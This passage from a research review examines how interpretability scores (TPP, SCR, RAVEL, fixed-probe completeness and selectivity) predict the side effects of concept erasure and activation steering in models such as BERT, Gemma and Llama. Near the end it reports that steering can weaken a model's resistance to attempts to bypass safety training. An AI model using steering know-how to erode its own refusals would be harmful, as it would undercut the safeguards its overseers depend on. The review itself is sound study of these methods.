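4. Subtract the average loss of the other three probes from the nurse probe's loss, and repeat for each profession.

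If the nurse probe loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 2 on average, the score for nurses is 0.18. A high score means that the latents affect their own profession much more than the others.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe that has learned a shortcut. For example, a researcher trains a profession probe on data in which every nurse is a woman and every surgeon is a man, so the probe can use either profession or gender. The researcher then finds the N latents whose average values differ most between women and men, sets them to zero, and tests the same probe on balanced data. The score is the probe's gain in accuracy divided by the gap between its original accuracy and that of a probe trained on balanced data. If the biased probe is 60% accurate, the balanced one is 90% accurate, and the edit raises the biased probe to 75%, the score is 0.5.

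Both measures use the original probe after the edit, whereas an interference test uses a newly trained one. The original probe can fail because the edit moved the information, even if a new probe could still decode it. Both measures also depend on N, the number of latents removed, just as purity depends on the size of the subspace.

### What the audit found

Chanin's audit, from May 2026, first measured noise. He ran each test five times on the same autoencoder for Gemma-2 2B, changing only the random seed. Some of the results were:

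| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Relative noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, Disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| RAVEL, Cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 2.8% |
| RAVEL, Iso | 0.736 | 0.018 | 2.5% |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.010 | 39% |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% |

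He calculates that the scores of two autoencoders, each tested once, must differ by about 3.9 standard deviations for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. For TPP with the usual 10 latents, that is a difference of about 0.04, which is larger than the average score.

RAVEL's noise is low only for the average of Cause and Iso. If the two varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013 instead of the observed 0.001. Runs with a higher Cause must therefore have had a lower Iso by almost the same amount. The seed seems to determine where a run falls on the trade-off between them. A difference in Iso alone between two single runs must be about 0.07 to stand out from the noise, compared with 0.004 for the average.

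Chanin next trained four quite different autoencoders and tested them at 28 points during training. A useful quality score should generally rise as an autoencoder learns. TPP fell during training for all four whenever it removed 50 or more latents. SCR also fell when it removed 500 latents, and at its usual setting of 10 it fell for two of the four.

He then compared four similar variants of one design, training each with three different seeds. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants. Four of these measured how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs activations, two came from a probing test with 113 datasets, and the last was RAVEL's average. RAVEL's Cause score was much less reliable, as a different variant scored best for each seed.

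A steady score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also used artificial activations made from 16,384 known features. He trained 35 autoencoders on them and ranked the autoencoders by how closely their directions matched the true ones. He then compared this ranking with the rankings from TPP and SCR, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse.

With 10 latents, TPP had almost no correlation with true quality (−0.03). The correlation rose to 0.60 with 500 latents. But it was even higher, at 0.71, on a control task with features that the autoencoders were too small to represent, where a good measure should have had no correlation.

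SCR did better with 10 latents, with a correlation of 0.65, but this fell to −0.15 with 100 latents and −0.64 with 500, where better autoencoders tended to get worse scores. Even with 10 latents, a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. SCR's correlation also ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 depending on how Chanin generated the artificial activations.

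Chanin recommends against using either measure to judge autoencoders. His results don't apply directly to purity and interference, which don't require selecting latents. But SCR's results also changed with the batch size used to train its probe, and any test built on trained probes can have that problem.

The synthetic test could not include RAVEL, because RAVEL needs a language model to answer questions and the artificial activations don't come from one. The evidence that RAVEL measures something real comes from deliberately broken autoencoders. When Chanin shuffled the directions of a Gemma autoencoder's latents, the autoencoder's average RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. An autoencoder with random weights, adjusted to have about the same number of active latents, scored 0.291.

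## Whether probe scores predict the side effects of an edit

To measure interference, Naowarat and colleagues train a new probe on the erased activations. This probe can adapt to the erasure, but the later layers of a running language model cannot. A probe trained on unedited activations and then kept fixed cannot adapt either, so it may be a better guide to what the edit does to the model.

### Fixed probes and retrained probes

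Suppose a model's activations have two coordinates. The second is 11 for surgeons and 9 for nurses. The first is 2 more than the second for women and 2 less for men. The gender probe with the widest gap between women and men subtracts the second coordinate from the first and predicts "woman" if the result is positive. This probe is always right. A researcher then erases profession by setting the second coordinate to zero.

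| Person | Activation | After erasure | Fixed probe: x₁ − x₂ | Retrained probe: x₁ − 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, surgeon | (13, 11) | (13, 0) | 13 | 3 |
| Man, surgeon | (9, 11) | (9, 0) | 9 | −1 |
| Woman, nurse | (11, 9) | (11, 0) | 11 | 1 |
| Man, nurse | (7, 9) | (7, 0) | 7 | −3 |

The fixed probe now labels everyone a woman, so half of its answers are wrong. A retrained probe avoids all mistakes just by moving its threshold to 10, so interference is 0%.

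The damage comes from shifting the average activation. If the researcher sets the second coordinate to its mean of 10 instead of 0, the fixed probe outputs 3, −1, 1 and −3, all correct. LEACE's formula does this by subtracting P(x − μ) instead of Px. Using the mean instead of 0 doesn't affect interference, because a retrained probe learns its own constants, but it can matter a great deal when the edited activations go back into a frozen network.

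The best retrained probe never makes more mistakes than a fixed probe of the same type, since it could copy the fixed probe's weights. When interference is high, fixed probes of that type therefore fail at least as often as the retrained one, but they may also fail often when interference is low.

A fixed probe may also read the concept differently from the model. With the earlier activations (Y, Y′, Y′), a probe that reads Y′ from the second coordinate is exactly as accurate as one that reads it from the third. Erasing the second coordinate ruins the probe that reads it and does not affect the other, and the model's later layers could resemble either probe.

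### Completeness and selectivity in BERT

Canby and colleagues judge edits with fixed probes. They argue that earlier critics of erasure showed only that a model could be retrained to use an erased concept. To explain an existing model, one needs to know whether it still uses the concept without retraining.

Their scores compare the probabilities a fixed probe gives before and after an edit. The distance δ between two sets of probabilities is half the sum of the absolute differences, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. For a target concept with k values:

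- completeness of a swap = 1 − δ(after, all probability on the new value)
- completeness of an erasure = 1 − k/(k − 1) × δ(after, equal probability for every value)
- fixed-probe selectivity = 1 − δ(after, before)/m, computed for the other concept, where m is the largest distance any edit could produce
- reliability = the harmonic mean of average completeness and average selectivity

Suppose a probe gives a 90% probability that a noun is plural before an edit and 60% after it. The distance is 0.3 and m is 0.9, so selectivity is 0.67. A score based on accuracy would show no harm, because the probe's answer is still "plural". Reliability is also more sensible than RAVEL's average of Cause and Iso for scoring an edit that does nothing. Such an edit has perfect selectivity but almost no completeness, so reliability, the harmonic mean of the two, is close to 0, while RAVEL's average is about 50%.

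In the main experiment, BERT had to supply the missing verb in Wikipedia sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door". The target concept was whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural, and the other concept was whether the nearer noun ("keys") is singular or plural. Canby and colleagues edited BERT's final-layer activation at the position of the missing verb. The fixed probes, small neural networks, were 99.4% accurate for the subject and 88.4% for the nearer noun.

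They compared two erasers, INLP and RLACE, with four methods meant to replace "singular" with "plural" or the reverse. AlterRep uses the same linear probes as INLP but pushes the activation to the opposite side of each probe's boundary instead of deleting the direction. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack come from research on fooling image classifiers. They change each coordinate of the activation by at most a set amount to make a neural-network probe predict the opposite value. The table gives each method's scores at the setting where it was most reliable.

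| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear swap | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Non-linear swap | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Non-linear swap | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Non-linear swap | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep's lead over INLP is striking because both use the same probes. But AlterRep was the most reliable method only in the last three layers. In layers 1 to 9, the three non-linear methods were more reliable. INLP and RLACE were the least reliable in nearly every layer.

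### Why erasure scores badly

Canby and colleagues suggest that the problem is the idea of a "nullified" activation. Changing the subject from singular to plural gives an activation that corresponds to a real sentence, with "boys" in place of "boy", but no English sentence has a subject without number. An erased activation is therefore unlike anything the fixed probe was trained on, and the probe's output for it may mean little.

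Unbalanced labels may also contribute. About 70% of the subjects are singular, so a well-calibrated probe with no evidence should assign "singular" a probability of about 70%. The completeness formula requires 50%, so a perfect erasure that left the probe at 70% would score only about 0.60. Canby and colleagues agree that the label proportions are the right target if the goal is to hide a concept from a retrained classifier.

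Low completeness in this test is therefore weak evidence that INLP or RLACE fails to remove information. A retrained probe is still the right way to measure leakage. The fixed-probe score is more relevant to predicting how a frozen model will behave after an edit, and someone with that goal might do better to replace a value than to delete it.

### The link with BERT's answers

Before any edit, BERT chose the correct verb form 98.6% of the time. More reliable edits generally reduced this accuracy more. At most settings, AlterRep made BERT choose the wrong form almost every time. The non-linear swaps could reduce accuracy as much, but only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where selectivity was lower.

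Part of this relationship follows from the types of edit. A perfect swap should make BERT get every verb wrong, while a perfect erasure should reduce its accuracy only to chance, about 50%. Swaps can therefore change accuracy more than erasures can, and they also have higher reliability scores.

The relationship also provides little evidence about side effects. Canby and colleagues attribute it largely to completeness, and the correct verb depends only on the subject, the concept they meant to change. The experiment shows that fixed probes can predict whether an edit has its intended effect. To test selectivity the same way, they would have needed a second task that depends on the nearer noun.

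### A follow-up on Llama and Pythia

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, applied the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is much larger than BERT, and Pythia-70M, which is smaller. Their own method, HDMI, needs no probe to make an edit. It follows the gradient that raises the model's score for the wanted verb form, such as "are", and lowers its score for the original form, such as "is". These are the results on the agreement task:

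| Method | Llama: completeness | Llama: selectivity | Llama: reliability | Pythia: completeness | Pythia: selectivity | Pythia: reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

AlterRep changes the target almost completely in both BERT and Pythia, but its selectivity in Pythia is less than half its selectivity in BERT. A method's good selectivity score in one model therefore doesn't guarantee a good score in another.

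The follow-up does not include any erasers, so it does not show whether swaps are also more reliable than erasure in these models. Khorasani and colleagues also evaluate edits only with fixed probes, not with the text the models then write. HDMI's completeness also needs some caution, because the final-layer activation largely determines the next word, so a probe that detects a plural subject may be responding to the coming "are".

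Some of their other selectivity scores are probably uninformative. They ran the methods on CausalGym, a collection of paired sentences that differ in one grammatical property, and used the most recent type of preposition as the other concept. In several of these tests, every method has a selectivity of exactly 1.00 in both models. That could happen if the prepositions in a test hardly vary, leaving almost nothing for an edit to disturb.

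### Features that look clean until someone steers them

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller and colleagues tested directly whether good disentanglement scores predict selective steering. They used a grammar with random choices to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, such as "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings." Each sentence has a known voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could also control how strongly two concepts were correlated, such as positive sentiment and the science domain.

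They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, then assessed the features with scores that require no edits. One score, the mean correlation coefficient, averages the correlation between each concept value and its most correlated feature. The others come from the DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) framework, which starts by training classifiers to predict each concept from all the features.

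DCI's disentanglement score depends on how much each feature contributes to predicting each concept. If R_ij is the share of feature i's importance that goes to concept j, then

D_i = 1 + Σ_j R_ij log R_ij

where the base of the logarithm is the number of concepts. The score is 1 for a feature that helps to predict only one concept. With four concepts, a feature that contributes equally to two of them scores 0.5. Completeness here has a different meaning from Canby and colleagues' score: it is high if a single feature is enough to predict a concept. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions, and an extra score, explicitness, is high if a simple classifier can make them.

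The autoencoders scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, but low on completeness. Their mean correlation coefficients were far from perfect and generally well below those of ordinary probes. Most features responded to a single concept, but each concept was spread over many features. A probe generally needed about ten of them to reach its full accuracy. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering a feature might not change its own concept enough, but would not change other concepts much.

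To steer toward science, for example, they took the feature most correlated with the science domain and set it to five times its highest value on the training sentences. They converted the features back into an activation, ran the rest of the model, and used probes on the final layer to measure the change in the log-odds of every concept value. Writing Δ_ij for the change in value j when they steer the feature for value i,

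steering selectivity of i = |Δ_ii| / Σ_j |Δ_ij|

where the sum covers only values of other concepts. Steering toward science thus incurs no penalty for making fantasy less likely. The table gives the average selectivity for each kind of autoencoder, at two strengths of correlation between science and positive sentiment in its training data.

| Autoencoder | Correlation | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
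|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (standard) | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| ReLU (standard) | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Top-K (keeps only the strongest features) | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Top-K (keeps only the strongest features) | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Shift (trained on differences between sentences) | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Shift (trained on differences between sentences) | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Every average is below 1, so the combined effect on other concepts was larger than the effect on the intended one. The best individual features reached selectivities of up to 1.29. A stronger correlation in the training data did not consistently reduce selectivity. Choosing features by their estimated effect on the output, instead of their correlation with the input, produced larger changes but slightly lower selectivity.

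One likely reason for the mismatch is that an autoencoder's encoder and decoder use different directions. The encoder determines which inputs activate a feature, while the decoder determines what the model receives when someone turns the feature up. DCI tests what the encoder detects. A feature that activates only for science sentences can still have a decoder direction that also pushes the model toward positive sentiment.

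DCI can also miss impurity in what can be read from a feature. If a feature contains a little information about sentiment but other features contain more, the classifier will mostly rely on the others, so the feature gets little credit for predicting sentiment and appears pure. A purity probe trained only on that feature can't rely on the others.

### Additive effects on several concepts

Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The sum predicted the combined effect almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00. Each feature still moved several concepts, however, so the additive effects do not show that the features act independently.

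Suppose that steering the science feature raises the log-odds of science by 4 and of positive sentiment by 2, while steering the positive-sentiment feature raises them by 1 and 5, respectively. If the effects are additive, steering both features raises the log-odds of science by 4 + 1 = 5 and of positive sentiment by 2 + 5 = 7. Steering one feature then doesn't change the effect of steering the other, but neither feature is selective, because selectivity requires the effects on the other concept, here 2 and 1, to be close to zero.

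Any linear system is additive in this way. If steering adds vectors a and b to an activation and a probe with weights w reads it, the combined change is wᵀ(a + b) = wᵀa + wᵀb for any a, b and w. The shift autoencoders edit the model's final layer, where the linear probes also measure the effect, so additivity is close to automatic for them. Additivity is more informative for the other autoencoders, which edit a middle layer with several non-linear layers above it.

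### How much the steering result proves

Adding concepts to the dataset would lower the selectivity ratio even if the feature stayed the same, because the denominator adds up the effects on all values of the other concepts. There are seven such values when steering toward science and nine when steering toward the past tense. A feature that changed all of them as much as the intended one would score between 0.11 and 0.14, so even the lowest average score, 0.25, is above what a completely unselective feature would get. At 0.25, the average effect on another value is about half the effect on the intended one. A two-valued concept also tends to count twice, because making the active voice more likely makes the passive less likely.

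Mueller and colleagues measured effects as changes in probe outputs, not in written text. They chose final-layer probes because that layer is close to the model's output, but a shift in a probe's log-odds may not change the words the model writes. They give a few examples of text, including one in which Gemma, steered toward science, continued "Once upon a time" with a story about a girl with a genetic disorder. Setting a feature to five times its maximum also takes the model outside its normal range, and a gentler edit might have fewer side effects.

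The experiment steers single autoencoder features, not the subspaces that LEACE or LDA would find, and it doesn't measure purity or interference. It shows that one family of disentanglement scores can be high while steering is unselective, but not whether steering a subspace with high purity and low interference would also be unselective.

### Close encodings and failures of composition

Geometry does help predict a different kind of error. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) predicted which facts an unedited language model would fail to combine. For example, Llama-3.2-3B may know who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born, yet be unable to give the birth year of the author of *1984*. They hypothesize that two concepts with similar directions are hard to use at the same time because each distorts the model's reading of the other. They call this "compositional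 interference", which differs from the error rate that Naowarat and colleagues measure.

For each two-step question, Lu and colleagues measured the angle between the model's activations on the two simpler questions that it combines. They kept only cases where the model answered both simpler questions correctly. The model was less accurate on the two-step question when the angle was smaller.

The headline correlation of −0.855 was calculated after grouping questions by closeness and averaging the accuracy within each group. This averaging removes most of the variation between individual questions. Across individual questions, the correlation is −0.210, so closeness accounts for only about 4% of the variance in whether the model is right.

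That correlation also depends on a preprocessing step. Activations cluster by topic and question type, so Lu and colleagues subtracted the average of each cluster before computing angles. Without this step the correlation was +0.178, so closer concepts went with more correct answers. The correction is reasonable, since they found the expected trend within pairs of clusters even in the raw data. However, they identified the clusters by inspecting plots, so their choices could have favoured the hypothesis.

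They found similarly weak correlations in two other settings:

| Task | Correlation for individual items |
|---|---|
| Two-step questions | −0.210 |
| Recalling facts in ten languages other than English | −0.081 (Chinese) to −0.288 (Dutch) |
| Following artificial commands such as "jump twice", in small models | −0.283 to +0.051 |

The positive correlations in the last row come from models that were already more than 99% accurate and so had few errors to predict.

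This is compatible with Mueller and colleagues' result. A weak average tendency can help a developer decide which questions to test first, and Lu and colleagues present their method for that purpose. But the developer can't rely on it to guarantee that a particular edit is safe. Lu and colleagues also did not edit the model, so their results are about its ordinary mistakes, not the side effects of steering.

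### When purity should predict a steering effect

Under simplified conditions, LEACE's purity predicts whether steering will disturb another concept. Suppose both concepts have two values, the probes are least-squares regressions, and the covariance matrix S of the activations is invertible. Let C be the covariance of the activations with the target concept, and C′ their covariance with the other concept.

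Steering often adds a multiple of the difference between two class averages, which points along C. The best fixed probe for the other concept has weights S⁻¹C′, so steering changes its output by a multiple of C′ᵀS⁻¹C. A purity probe in the LEACE subspace receives only the number CᵀS⁻¹x, whose covariance with the other concept is CᵀS⁻¹C′, which equals C′ᵀS⁻¹C. Purity is therefore perfect exactly when steering doesn't change the fixed probe's output.

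In this idealised case, the results of all the tests depend only on r, the correlation between the best least-squares predictions of the two concepts. If R² replaces error rates, rescaled purity is 1 − r² and rescaled interference is r². With r = 0.5, they are 0.75 and 0.25, and steering toward one concept also changes the output of the fixed probe for the other.

The match holds only at the layer being edited. It also implies symmetry, because r is the same whichever concept comes first. If steering toward A raises the fixed probe's score for B, then steering toward B must raise the fixed probe's score for A.

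### Side effects in larger language models

Real side effects are often asymmetric. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B each toward about 50 behaviours, such as thoroughness or initiative. Another language model rated the generated text for 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. The experiment used 96 prompts and five strengths for each direction, and produced about 128,000 texts per model.

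Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 points for random directions. One pattern explained about 64% of the variation. Many directions made answers more elaborate or more terse, which changed many ratings together.

Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Neither r nor any other symmetric score can predict both signs correctly for these pairs.

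Ong and colleagues tested several such scores and found that the cosine similarity between two steering directions explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects. The best of five alternatives reached 23%. One alternative whitens the directions before taking their cosine similarity. The result equals r exactly if the whitening uses S and the directions are differences between class averages. This score predicted side effects best on the two Gemma models, while plain cosine similarity did best on Qwen. Safety researchers sometimes check that a new direction has a low cosine similarity with the direction for refusing harmful requests, but this similarity did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusals.

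Fixed probes were more useful once Ong and colleagues accounted for the layers between the edit and the probe. They used unsteered text to train a linear probe for each behaviour a few layers above the edit, and to learn a map that predicts how a change at the edited layer is altered on its way to the probe. To forecast a side effect, they passed the steering direction through the map and applied the probe to the result. This correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of the cases it flagged, and it can give different answers for the two directions of a pair.

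This is the strongest evidence that probes can help predict side effects, although the method gets the sign wrong in at least a fifth of flagged cases. It also supports the earlier suspicion about single-layer scores. A purity or interference score describes the activations where the edit is made, but the side effect depends on how later layers process the change.

### Strength and general damage

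The side effects of steering along a direction also depend on the steering strength, which a score for the direction alone does not measure. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two sizes of Gemma 2. It found that increasing the strength of the adjustable methods generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects.

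No activation-steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without causing more side effects overall. On the larger model, a method called A-PSR raised the concept-expression score by 1.30 points on a 0-to-2 scale, with an average normalised loss of 0.12 on the other measures. Methods that learn their edit through training tended to have better trade-offs than simpler ones, such as adding the difference between class averages. When Yang and colleagues switched from English to other languages, the intended effect often remained, but the answers became less relevant and less fluent.

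Many of these side effects are drops in measures such as fluency, mathematical reasoning, general knowledge and resistance to attempts to bypass safety training. A probe for another labelled concept, such as gender or tense, would miss them. Someone who plans to steer a model can use probe scores to discard clearly entangled directions, but still needs to test the steered model at the intended strength.
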